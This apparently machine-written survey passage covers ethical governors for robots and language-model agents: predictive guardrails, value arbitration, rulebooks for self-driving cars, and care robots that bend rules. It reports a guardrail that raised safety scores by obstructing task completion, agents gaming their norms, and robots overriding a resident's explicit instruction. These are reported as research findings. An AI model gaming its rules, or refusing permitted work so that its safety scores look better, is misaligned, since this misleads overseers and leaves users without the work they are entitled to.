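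A robot with the engine then had to cross a corridor in which five others were moving around. This tested only the robot's own safety and involved no ethical choice. Over 54 runs, it spent 2% of its time within 22 centimetres of another robot, while a robot that made no predictions and used only its infrared sensors spent 25%. The robot with the engine took about 32 seconds to cross, compared with 20 for the other. In pure simulation, where the internal model matched the world almost exactly, the robot with the engine spent only 0.3% of its time that close to another robot, so imperfect prediction made the real robot somewhat less safe.

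Other robots are easy to predict when they run a known program, but people don't run one. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) put an agent with a consequence engine in the lowest of four tiers of "reflective" agents. It can predict what an action would lead to and block some actions based on those predictions. An agent in the next tier would also learn from experience and correct its models. That could reduce prediction errors, although the agent would be working with a poor model while it learned.

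Comparing options can make the effects of prediction errors worse. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts too optimistically. Suppose a robot has ten possible moves, scored by their danger to a person. Nine should score 4 and the tenth should score 10, but the simulator wrongly gives the tenth 0. An engine that picks the lowest score will choose the tenth move every time. A veto that uses the same simulator would allow that move but wouldn't steer the robot towards it.

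### The number of actions and the time to simulate them

The engine could consider only about 30 actions at a time. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half-second cycle, enough for 30 ten-second predictions. Even this speed required a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, because the e-puck's own computer was too weak.

The designers made each action a move to one point on a six-by-five grid. The grid covered only a square metre around the hole and the goal, since a grid over the whole arena would have exceeded the limit. If the best rescue required moving anywhere else, the engine could not find it. Dennis and colleagues found a similar problem when they recreated the experiment on a simulated five-by-five grid. Their robot could move only in straight lines and had no option to go around the hole, so it could not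 save a person on the far side without falling in itself.

The engine also simulated only single actions, not sequences, so it would have missed a rescue that needed the robot to step back before moving across, unless a single move happened to produce the same path. Simulating every sequence would have taken many more simulations, because 30 actions can form 900 sequences of two and 27,000 of three.

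In a later version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used humanoid Nao robots. Dennis and Fisher explain that this version sampled a subset of the options rather than evaluating every point on a grid. Sampling saves time, but it can miss a good action. The corridor robot instead saved time by ignoring goals and other robots outside an area around itself, so it ran about nine simulations per cycle.

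More computing power would not remove every limit on how far ahead a robot can usefully look. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* points out that almost every action leads to danger if the simulation continues for long enough, so a robot that avoided all of these actions would be unable to act. The corridor robot looked between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead, and shortened the prediction for an action when it found danger. The same paper suggests giving distant dangers less weight, which would let a robot look further ahead while still being able to act.

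### Predicting the actions of software agents

Recent governors apply the same idea to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. These tasks have no physics simulator, so another language model predicts what an action will do. Researchers call a model that makes such predictions a world model.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project then works, but other services that depend on the old version break. A check on the action alone would probably allow the change.

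For each candidate action, SafePred's world model describes the next screen and the likely effect on the whole task. It then lists the safety policies that these outcomes would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. The agent may choose any action whose score is no higher than a set threshold. If no action qualifies, SafePred sends the agent an explanation of the risks, and the agent revises its plan and repeats the process with new candidates.

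SafePred does not simulate the steps in between, because its designers considered long chains of predictions unreliable. It also tests each action against a threshold, so it is closer to a veto based on predictions than to the second branch of Winfield's rule. If every possible action, including doing nothing, carried a high risk, SafePred could keep requesting alternatives until it ran out of attempts.

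Chen and colleagues reported safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, and up to 21.4% better task performance than governors that did not predict outcomes. However, they classed every attack in one benchmark as a short-term risk, so the results on that benchmark provide little evidence about predicting delayed harm.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach more broadly, running four language models on office-type computer tasks and simulated household tasks. Each model worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, or with a governor that could block an action based on its predicted outcome.

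On the computer tasks, the blocking governor raised all four models' safety scores by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. With the governor, the models processed about six times as much text on the computer tasks and about three times as much on the household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another predictive governor, also identifies the cost per action as a problem when language models do the predicting.

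Predictions of risk generally became less reliable further into the future, as they had for the robots. High overall accuracy could hide this, because most actions were harmless, so a world model could score well while missing many of the dangerous ones.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the predictions to test whether their content mattered. When they inverted the predictions for one model, its safety score on the computer tasks rose from 85 to 90, but its task completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule, so a high safety score can come from obstructing the agent's work instead of foreseeing what its actions would lead to.

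They also replaced the predictions with real results by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions. Knowing exactly what the next action would do did not prevent violations later in the task, so better one-step prediction alone would probably not have made this agent much safer.

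## Weighing several values against one another

Winfield's consequence engine compared actions by the physical danger they would cause. A robot in someone's home also affects that person's privacy, dignity and freedom to choose, but a simulator of moving bodies provides no evidence about these.

### Why one evaluator is not enough

Suppose a care robot detects a crash in a bathroom. A simulator could predict how soon the robot would reach the person inside. To assess the effect on privacy, the governor would also need information about who sees the robot's camera images and whether the person agreed to this, and for dignity, how the person feels about being found undressed on the floor. This information would have to come from records, data-sharing rules, or the person.

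Dennis and Fisher similarly argued in 2018 that simulating flows of information might be enough to judge privacy risks on social media, but probably not in a small group such as a family and its health workers. To respect someone's autonomy, a robot may have to ask questions first. For example, a support robot might check that a person who smokes at home knows the risks, and then let them smoke.

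Governors use specific features, such as safety and privacy, and have to choose between them when they conflict. A single overall goal, such as human well-being, might avoid this choice, but Dennis and Fisher argued that well-being is hard to write as a function that a program can maximise. They also advised against standard techniques for optimising several objectives at once, because these make a decision harder to explain and verify.

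Their governor therefore has a separate evidential reasoner for each ethical feature, and an arbiter that receives the reasoners' evidence. That evidence could include how severe an effect is, how certain it is and how many people it affects. Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, show the design with four reasoners, for politeness, dignity, privacy and safety.

The 2018 paper did not include a working version, and it left open how the arbiter should choose.

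### The implementation in Jason

Cardoso, Ene and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem*, described a first prototype with two reasoners. One simulated physical outcomes to judge safety, and the other used its own past history to judge whether an action respected human autonomy. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, turned this into a general framework. They wrote it in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and made each part of the governor a separate agent:

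1. The execution agent, which carries out actions, asks all the evidential reasoners for suggestions.
2. Each reasoner suggests one action and attaches either a score or a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "maybe".
3. The arbiter waits until every reasoner has replied, makes a selection and sends it to the execution agent.

The general code covers only the arbiter's methods of choosing and the messages between the agents. A developer adds the reasoning for a particular application.

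The first application was a simulated inspection of a site with radiation. A human visited a series of positions on a grid, and a robot tried to keep the human out of cells with low, medium or high radiation. The safety reasoner could suggest moving towards the human or giving a warning. The autonomy reasoner could suggest moving away or staying put, with a higher score if the human was annoyed. The program counted the human as annoyed once the robot had been close by for four steps in a row.

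The arbiter multiplied each score by a weight for the reasoner that sent it, and chose the suggestion with the highest result. In the example code, safety had a weight of 1.2 and autonomy had a weight of 1. If the human was near a high-radiation cell and the robot was not close enough to help, the safety reasoner gave "move towards the human" a score of 3. If the human was still annoyed, the autonomy reasoner also gave "stay put" a score of 3. When both were true, the weighted scores were 3.6 and 3, so the robot approached.

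Cardoso and colleagues then varied the weights and ran 200 steps of the simulation for each setting. With more weight on autonomy, the human entered radiation cells more often, and the increase in high-radiation cells was clearest when autonomy alone determined the robot's choices. With more weight on safety, the robot followed the human around and annoyed them for longer, but the human's exposure did not fall because the warnings already had high scores and a larger weight did not produce more of them.

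The second application was a smart home that detected tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Each of four reasoners could suggest one action: the legal reasoner could suggest warning the authorities, the privacy reasoner warning the teenager, the safety reasoner warning the parents, and the reliability reasoner keeping a log. The arbiter forwarded every action with a "yes". If no action had a "yes", it forwarded the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner, in the order safety, legal, privacy, reliability.

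In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner returned "yes", because this was the first time the home had detected smoking. The home therefore warned the teenager, although privacy ranked third. The run showed that the framework could use a second method of choosing, but the ranking had no effect on the result.

Neither application fully carried out Dennis and Fisher's proposal, in which the evidential reasoners all assess the same options. In the smart home, each reasoner assessed only its own suggestion. If the reliability reasoner had recommended logging the teenager's smoking, the privacy reasoner could not have flagged it as a privacy problem.

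### Weighted sums, priorities and thresholds

Other arbiters could assess every option for every value. Suppose the robot outside the bathroom has three options, and its reasoners score each one for safety and privacy from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The scores are invented.

| Option | Safety | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter with the camera on and send video to a nurse | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
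| Enter with the camera off and offer help | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Call through the door and wait for an answer | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by the importance of the value and adds the results. For an option a with scores s₁(a), s₂(a) and so on, the total is:

U(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + …

With equal weights of 0.5, the totals are the averages in the table, so the arbiter chooses the second option.

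*Strict priority* ranks the values and uses a lower one only to break ties. If s₁ is the score for the most important value, option a beats option b when:

s₁(a) > s₁(b), or s₁(a) = s₁(b) and s₂(a) > s₂(b)

The robot enters with its camera on if safety comes first and waits outside if privacy does. Under neither ranking does it choose the second option, the only one that does fairly well on both values.

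A *threshold* rejects any option that scores too low on some value. If the governor vetoes options with a privacy score below 3, it removes the first option and leaves the other two. It must then use another method to choose between them or leave the choice to the governed system. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) formalises this test for software agents in general. An agent sets a minimum for each value and accepts only what meets every minimum, so a high score on one value cannot make up for a failure on another.

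In their version, anything the agent has not assessed for a value passes the test for that value. This would be risky in a governor, because an option would pass the privacy test whenever the privacy reasoner failed to return a score. Treating missing scores as failures would be safer for privacy, but a broken reasoner could then block every option, including the one that gets help to an injured person.

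The Jason arbiter from the inspection task would not consider the second option, a compromise, because it receives only the option each reasoner ranks first. The safety reasoner would suggest the first option and the privacy reasoner the third, each with a score of 9. The arbiter replaces its current best choice only if it finds a higher score, so with equal weights it would keep whichever suggestion it processed first. With the 1.2 weight for safety, it would choose the first option.

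Ethan, the aircraft system mentioned earlier, ranked plans by a strict order of priority among the principles they violated, instead of by scores. According to Dennis, it set aside the principles that two plans both violated and compared each plan's most serious remaining violation. The plan with the more serious violation ranked lower. If these were equally serious, the plan that violated more principles ranked lower.

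In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft could continue and risk colliding with a manned aircraft, turn left and damage airport equipment, or turn right and risk hitting people. Either turn would also damage the unmanned aircraft, so the choice between them depended on comparing the damage to equipment with the risk to people, and the aircraft turned left.

This rule treats a concern as either violated or not. It would therefore give a remote risk of hitting someone the same weight as a near-certain one, unless a reasoner had already filtered out the remote risk as too small to report. Dennis left how to handle risk and uncertainty for future work. GRACE, a later governor, also uses priorities, but it applies them to normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action.

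### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, developed a method that can combine strict priority with weighted sums. Their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), defines a rule as a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x). An outcome includes the paths of the car and everyone around it. The number is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule, and higher for worse violations.

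A speed rule, for example, can measure how long the car stays above the limit, and a harm rule can measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. These rules still guide the car when it cannot comply, because braking before an unavoidable collision reduces the energy transferred.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

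for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the designers rank all the rules in a single order, this is strict priority. If two rules have equal rank, the designers can merge them into a weighted sum. If they leave two rules unranked relative to each other, some outcomes are incomparable. In the bathroom case, if they left safety and privacy unranked, none of the three options would beat another.

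Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets a stationary obstacle. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. The most important rule is to avoid getting stuck, so both ways of passing are better than stopping. But the rulebook does not rank staying in the lane against keeping a safe distance, so it does not favour either way of passing. Their planner squeezed past when the engineers ranked the lane rule higher, and crossed the boundary when they ranked distance higher.

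In another experiment, the engineers gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards the car, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the car would have more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The engineers then made avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault a higher priority than avoiding those caused by a third party. With this change, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

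Under the second ranking, the planner accepted a faster collision to avoid being at fault. The method also allows designers to rank the severity of harm above fault. The planner followed both rulebooks correctly, so the experiment shows that its choice depended heavily on how the designers ranked the rules.

Censi and colleagues thought that engineers should not make these choices alone. They wanted national or global regulations, set after public debate, to fix the priorities for safety and liability, and manufacturers to settle the rest. They also proved that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A manufacturer could therefore refine a regulator's rulebook in these ways without overturning the preferences it had set.

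The company's cars used about 15 rules at the time. The engineers estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A rulebook guides the car's planner directly, so it is not a separate governor, but an arbiter could use the same comparison.

### Arguments between stakeholders

A single scale or ranking does not show whose values it represents. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) instead designed an advisor that represents each stakeholder separately. They named it after the cricket that acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder supplies norms and the values behind them, and the advisor builds arguments from these norms and observed facts.

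Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The advisor constructs five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Claim | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, and then do not tell the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | The smoking is illegal, so tell the police | Health, legality |
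| C | Manufacturer | Do not report customers unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | Medical use would not count as illegal | None |
| E | Observation | The use is recreational | None |

The advisor then looks for sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that together counter every attack from outside the set. Argument E defeats D, because D assumes medical use. Argument B conflicts with both A and C. This leaves two possible sets: B and E, which means telling the police, and A, C and E, which means not telling them.

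To choose between these sets, the advisor uses a ranking of the values. Liao and colleagues put legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They tried two ways of applying this ranking to whole sets:

- Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it has a value that ranks at least as high. Only the first set includes legality, so it wins and the home calls the police.
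- Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie.

The final decision therefore depends on an assumed ranking, as it does with strict priority. If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic principle would select the second set, and the home would not call the police.

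The decision depends on the arguments as well as the ranking of values. If the home had no evidence that the use was recreational, D would stand and defeat B. The legal argument would then no longer apply, so the home would not call the police, however highly it ranked legality. A weighted sum that gave "tell the police" a fixed score for legality would not account for this. The advisor can also explain its decision by listing which arguments defeated which, and a family could challenge a specific step.

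Liao and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed the ranking of values, and suggested that another layer of argument might be needed to settle the ranking. They also saw a fairness problem, since a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's could write them to win. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper, kept the central idea of reaching moral agreements through norms and argumentation.

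### Whether the weights are arbitrary

A critic could say that these methods only turn a designer's opinions into numbers. The 20% bonus for safety in the Jason code is not derived from any ethical principle, and Arkin's group chose the weights for its guilt calculation arbitrarily. The criticism also applies to strict priority, because someone has to choose the ranking.

One reply is that the exact weights often do not matter. In the bathroom case, let w be the weight of safety and 1 − w the weight of privacy. The totals for the three options are 2 + 7w, 7 − w and 9 − 6w. The second option wins whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.625. Two people who set w at 0.45 and 0.6 weigh the values differently but would want the robot to take the same action. A designer can calculate such ranges and ask people only about the cases where a reasonable change in the weights would change the action.

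The list of values also affects the result. Suppose the designer adds a reasoner for dignity, and it gives the three options the same scores as the privacy reasoner because the camera counts against both values. With equal weights, the averages become 4.3, 6.7 and 7, and the robot now waits outside. Safety's share of the total fell from a half to a third, although nobody decided that it should matter less. Dennis and Fisher noted that researchers do not yet understand what makes a suitable ethical feature. Ethan, for instance, treated collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety.

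Designers can also test weights by their results, as Cardoso and colleagues did with the radiation task. This reveals clearly bad settings, such as those that annoy the human without improving the human's safety, but choosing the best setting still requires someone to decide how much annoyance is acceptable to prevent one step into a radiation cell.

Even carefully chosen scores can fail when circumstances change. In an example from Dennis, a smart home scored people leaving the house at −1, turning the lights on at −1, and people being safe at 10. It followed a version of double effect that requires a positive total and forbids the machine to intend any negative consequence. During a fire, evacuation had a clearly positive total, but the rule blocked it because the home would have had to intend people leaving, which had a negative score, as a means to safety. A score of −1 for leaving may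 be sensible on an ordinary evening. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues proposed that the governor take in information about its context and update the parts of its values that are affected.

Recent work tries to reduce how much designers must write by hand. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses advisors based on argumentation to supervise a program that learns by trial and error. The thesis includes an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisors' decisions, including the reasons a norm does not apply in some situation. This could make an advisor like Jiminy easier to build, but its priorities could still be wrong, because arguments extracted from past decisions would reproduce any bias in those decisions.

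Alcaraz also describes a new risk, "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms, for example by creating a situation where an inconvenient norm no longer applies. An agent may have more chances to do this when its norms contain more exceptions.

### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers hold that values such as safety and privacy are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. If they are right, adding safety points to privacy points makes no more sense than adding metres to kilograms. Better weights would not help, because a weight is an exchange rate between the two values, and on this view no such rate exists.

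A governor can make some comparisons without an exchange rate. Suppose the robot outside the bathroom had a fourth option that scored 5 for safety and 6 for privacy. The second option scores higher on both, so the governor could discard the fourth without comparing safety with privacy. Thresholds don't need an exchange rate either, since the governor compares each value only with its own minimum. But neither method can choose between the second and third options, because each scores higher than the other on one value and both pass the privacy threshold.

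Strict priority can choose between the two options without adding scores, but it lets any gain in safety, however small, outweigh any loss of privacy. If the first option scored 6.1 for safety instead of 9, a governor that put safety first would still choose it over the second, giving up 5 points of privacy for a tenth of a point of safety. Anyone who doubts that the two values can be compared has even less reason to accept this than to accept a moderate weight. Coarser scores would turn such small differences into ties, but the designer would then have to decide how large a difference counts.

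Rulebooks make incommensurability more explicit, because designers can leave two rules unranked. But the car must still choose one path, so in the process that Censi and colleagues describe, developers keep adding priorities until the planner has a complete order. The rulebook can record that the regulator did not compare two values, but someone else then compares them before the car drives. If nobody does, the choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as which path the planner examined first.

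People choose between safety and privacy when, for instance, they decide whether to put a camera in an elderly parent's home. This suggests that the values can be compared in particular cases, even if no single exchange rate applies to every case. The Andersons' principle fits this view better than a weighted sum does, because it came from judgements of particular cases, though it still needs numerical scores for each value. Dennis and Fisher accepted that, without an agreed theory of morality, a governor built on such features can probably at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

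The people affected can also make some of these comparisons. Liao and colleagues suggested that users could rank the values in systems that are not safety-critical, while certification authorities rank them in systems that are. A care robot could ask its owner in advance whether to use the camera after a fall. That answer would settle the bathroom case for the owner, but not for a guest who falls there.

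## Letting values override rules

A governor that scores every option treats a rule as at most one more factor to weigh. Pro-social rule bending instead keeps the rules as the default and lets the governor set one aside when breaking it would serve the people concerned. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) takes the idea from Morrison, a management researcher who studied it in people. She defines it as deliberately breaking a rule to make someone better off. For example, a nurse might let a family stay past visiting hours with a dying patient.

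### Why a governor might break its own rules

*Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) also discusses a car that has to break a traffic rule to avoid an accident. Unlike the car in Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' example, this one has learned to do so from human drivers.

The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but nobody can foresee every exception a rule will need. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, points out that for this reason lawmakers use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave particular cases to the courts. He concludes that a truly ethical agent must be able to consider violating a norm, which it cannot do if its programmer has deleted every forbidden action from its options. He limits this point to open-ended settings. In a small, well-defined system, such as an electronic marketplace that offers its users only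 legal moves, the designer can foresee every situation, so following rules is enough.

Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur also studied when people break rules for others' benefit. They asked participants to imagine distributing COVID-19 vaccines under a rule that reserved them for a high-risk group. Participants could follow the rule or give a few doses to social influencers, which might do more good overall. Neither strict rule-following nor maximising total benefit fully explained the answers. The researchers concluded that a machine should bend a rule only when the expected gain is large and the harm from breaking it is small. This finding describes how people behave and does not prove that they are right to do so.

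### The medication robot

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) presented a governor whose "character" an operator can tune to suit where the robot works. One of their simulated robots reminds an older resident to take medicine. If the resident does not take it, the robot can record the missed dose, which respects the resident's autonomy, or alert a care-worker, which protects the resident's wellbeing. It can also repeat the reminder, which partly protects wellbeing and still leaves the choice to the resident.

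The robot's planner sends these options to the governor at every step of the simulation. Ramanayake and Nallur, in *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, a set of talk slides, list the two rules that the governor checks:

1. Do not disobey the user's instructions.
2. If the resident acknowledged the reminder and did not take the medicine, alert the care-worker.

The governor then scores each option for autonomy and wellbeing. Following the resident's instructions gets the highest autonomy score. Recording the missed dose gets a positive score, while alerting the care-worker scores as low as disobeying an instruction. Each reminder after the first lowers the autonomy score more than the one before.

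The wellbeing score comes from a gamma distribution, a lopsided probability curve of possible outcomes. The curve shifts towards worse outcomes when the medicine matters more or when the resident has missed several doses in a row. Another reminder adds a fixed amount to wellbeing.

Next, the governor consults its knowledge base, a collection of past cases with an expert's opinion on whether the robot's action was acceptable. Each case records the action, what the robot perceived and the scores it calculated. In the 2023 robot, the program found the three cases most similar to the current one and took a weighted vote. Each case's weight was 1 divided by its distance from the current situation, up to a maximum of 5. Cases at distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 would therefore have weights of 5, 4 and 2, so the two more distant cases together could outvote the closest.

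Finally, the governor applies three character variables: the robot's preference for the resident's autonomy, its preference for the resident's wellbeing, and the amount of risk it will accept. A stronger preference for a value lowers the score an option needs on that value before the governor will let the option break a rule. A higher risk setting raises the limit on expected risk.

The governor breaks a rule only if both of these conditions hold:

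- The action fits the robot's character, meaning that its scores are within the thresholds and its expected risk is below the limit.
- The expert cases support the action.

Otherwise the rule stands. A large gain cannot override it without support from the cases, whereas in a weighted sum it could. Neither the rules nor the values always come first, unlike in strict priority.

### One missed painkiller, two characters

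Suppose the resident has already missed two doses of a painkiller, then acknowledges a reminder to take it but leaves the tablet on the table. Rule 2 requires the robot to alert the care-worker. Two of the characters Ramanayake and Nallur tested accept high risk, but one prioritizes autonomy and the other wellbeing.

In an example with invented numbers, only recording the missed dose scores 0.4 for autonomy, and the autonomy threshold is 0.2 for the first robot and 0.6 for the second. Assuming this option is acceptable according to the expert cases, the first robot may break rule 2 if the risk is also within its limit, because the score is above its threshold. The second robot alerts the care-worker because the score is too low.

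In this situation, the simulated robot that put wellbeing first followed the rules, and the one that put autonomy first did not.

Ramanayake and Nallur ran six versions of the dilemma with four characters. They varied the number of doses already missed and the importance of the medicine, which could be low (e.g. a painkiller), medium (e.g. blood pressure medicine) or high (e.g. insulin). Each number in the table stands for one pattern of behaviour. Pattern 6 is the one that follows the rules.

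| Importance of medicine | Doses already missed | High autonomy, very low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High wellbeing, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All four robots followed the rules when the medicine was as important as insulin, and when the patient had missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance. Their characters made a difference only when less was at stake, which is where a designer would want them to. The robot that put wellbeing first departed from the rule-following pattern in one of six cases, and each of the others did so in three.

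The moderate robot is harder to interpret. It behaved like the risk-taking robot in the first case and like the very cautious one in the second and fourth, so it was not simply a milder version of either. Someone who chose "moderate" for a relative's robot could not have predicted this from the label.

### What the ethicists and users thought

Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), taking into account each robot's character, its rules and the expert opinions in its knowledge base. Most scores were 3 or higher, which Ramanayake and Nallur considered a positive reaction.

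One ethicist found it unacceptable for a robot to keep asking the resident to take the medicine. The autonomy score already penalises repeated reminders, but apparently not enough for this ethicist. The second ethicist gave the two high-autonomy robots only a neutral rating when they followed the rules after two missed doses of a medium-importance medicine. This ethicist expected such robots to favour autonomy more strongly, even against the expert opinion. The governor cannot do that because its design requires the experts' support for breaking a rule.

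Two raters are too few to establish whether the behaviour is acceptable in general. Since they took each robot's character into account, their scores also partly measure whether the robot acted in character, which it could do even if it should not have been given that character.

Ramanayake and Nallur also tested reactions among care-workers and older adults in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls what appears to be an autonomous machine. On average, trust rose significantly more for the rule-bending robots. Participants were satisfied with the robots' explanations, but these had less effect on trust. Such a study can show that people like well-judged rule bending, but because a person controlled the robots, it cannot show that the governor would judge well.

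### The robot outside the bathroom

The 2023 paper compared rule bending with other methods. A simulated robot follows a resident around the home to record daily activities and watch for emergencies. The resident tells it not to follow them into the bathroom, then stays inside. The robot can wait outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery. Its character settings, on a scale from 1 to 10, are 9 for wellbeing, 3 for autonomy and 3 for availability (keeping enough charge to be useful).

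The second robot followed only the rules, and the third added up its scores for the three values. A normal visit lasted 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and each simulation step represented 30 seconds.

| Situation | Rules only | Sum of values | Rule bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
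| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident has had three emergencies before | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

If the resident had collapsed, the rules-only robot would have waited outside indefinitely. The rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes, the average visit length plus one standard deviation. It also went in when the resident was just slow, and Ramanayake and Nallur admit that it then violated the resident's autonomy for no gain. The two situations look the same from outside the door, so a robot that enters in time to help after a collapse will sometimes walk in on a resident who is fine.

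The comparison with the third robot is weaker evidence for rule bending, because that robot's scores made going in almost impossible. Going in scored −0.7 for disobeying the resident and +0.7 for checking on their wellbeing, a total of 0. Waiting scored +1 for obedience plus a wellbeing score that fell towards −1 but never quite reached it. Availability scored the same either way, so waiting always scored slightly higher. The robot probably went in at step 271 only because the difference had become too small for the program to register. If the penalty for disobedience had been 0.5 instead of 0.7, the robot would have gone in after about 33 minutes under the same formula. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one badly chosen number more than any general weakness in adding up values.

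The resident with a history of emergencies shows how much depends on the expert cases. The rule-bending robot went in 10 minutes earlier for this resident, but the wellbeing formula does not explain this. Ten minutes after the robot loses sight of the resident, the formula gives waiting a score of 0.29 if there have been no past emergencies and 0.95 if there have been three. It therefore rates waiting as safer for the person more likely to need help, until the order reverses at the 15-minute point. The earlier entry probably came from the stored expert cases.

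In a fifth situation, the robot's battery was nearly empty. From step 13, the cases supported leaving to charge, but the governor blocked this because of the character check, and the robot stayed near the resident until step 26.

### Flexibility and predictability

Rules let other people plan, as in Bench-Capon's example of traffic law, which lets drivers know which side of the road others will use. He adds that a prudent driver still expects to meet an oncoming car on the wrong side occasionally, since its driver may have a good reason to be there. A resident who tells a robot to stay out of the bathroom relies on a rule in the same way. If the robot's governor can bend rules, the resident can count on obedience only until the thresholds and stored cases favour going in.

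Ramanayake and Nallur argue that giving a flexible robot a character makes it predictable again. People already explain the behaviour of machines by attributing human traits to them, so a resident could learn that this robot puts health before privacy, much as they would learn it about a nurse. The resident would then know roughly what to expect, but not that the robot comes in after 15 minutes, which is what they would most want to know. An operator could simulate common situations and tell the resident the results, but this would make the robot more predictable only in those situations.

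Predictability also depends on the knowledge base. The 2023 robot's expert opinion rested on the judgement of one experienced elder-care practitioner, who validated its cases. Another practitioner might put more weight on privacy, and a resident would have no way to know whose judgement the robot's decisions reflected. When Ramanayake and Nallur tested their governors on unfamiliar scenarios, performance improved as they added more cases and more varied ones, but cases from one dilemma were of limited use in another. This is a risk because the search returns the three nearest cases even if none is close. A designer could reduce the risk by making the governor keep to the rule whenever the nearest case is too far away.

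With this design, an engineer can find the cases that led to a bad decision and correct them. GRACE relies on a moral advisor for corrections. *Immune Moral Models?* also suggests treating repeated overrides as a sign that a rule is incomplete or needs changing. If the robot enters the bathroom after 15 minutes every week, the home could replace the rule with one that allows this, and the resident could then agree or object.

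The person who is authorised to set up the robot also chooses its character, and may not be the resident. A care home that fears blame for an undetected fall has a reason to set wellbeing high and autonomy low, which is the kind of conflict of interest that Matthias saw in armed robots. The two conditions also allow any rule to be overridden in principle, given enough support from the cases and a permissive character, whereas nothing could outweigh a prohibition in Arkin's governor. Overriding a rule is tolerable when the worst outcome is an intrusion or an unreported painkiller. For graver harms, a designer could keep a short list of rules that the governor may never override, and accept that the list will sometimes be wrong.

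Ramanayake and Nallur have applied the method to three simulated care robots, including a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see and speak through it. None of the published simulations involved a real resident. The 2024 paper was the latest on Ramanayake's publication list as of May 2026.

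## Proposing actions of its own

The rule-bending robot could choose only among options its planner had listed. Likewise, an obligation in Arkin's governor could not start an attack that the controller had not proposed. A proactive governor can propose its own options, so it can act even when the governed system has missed a problem.

### Adding an action that a rule requires

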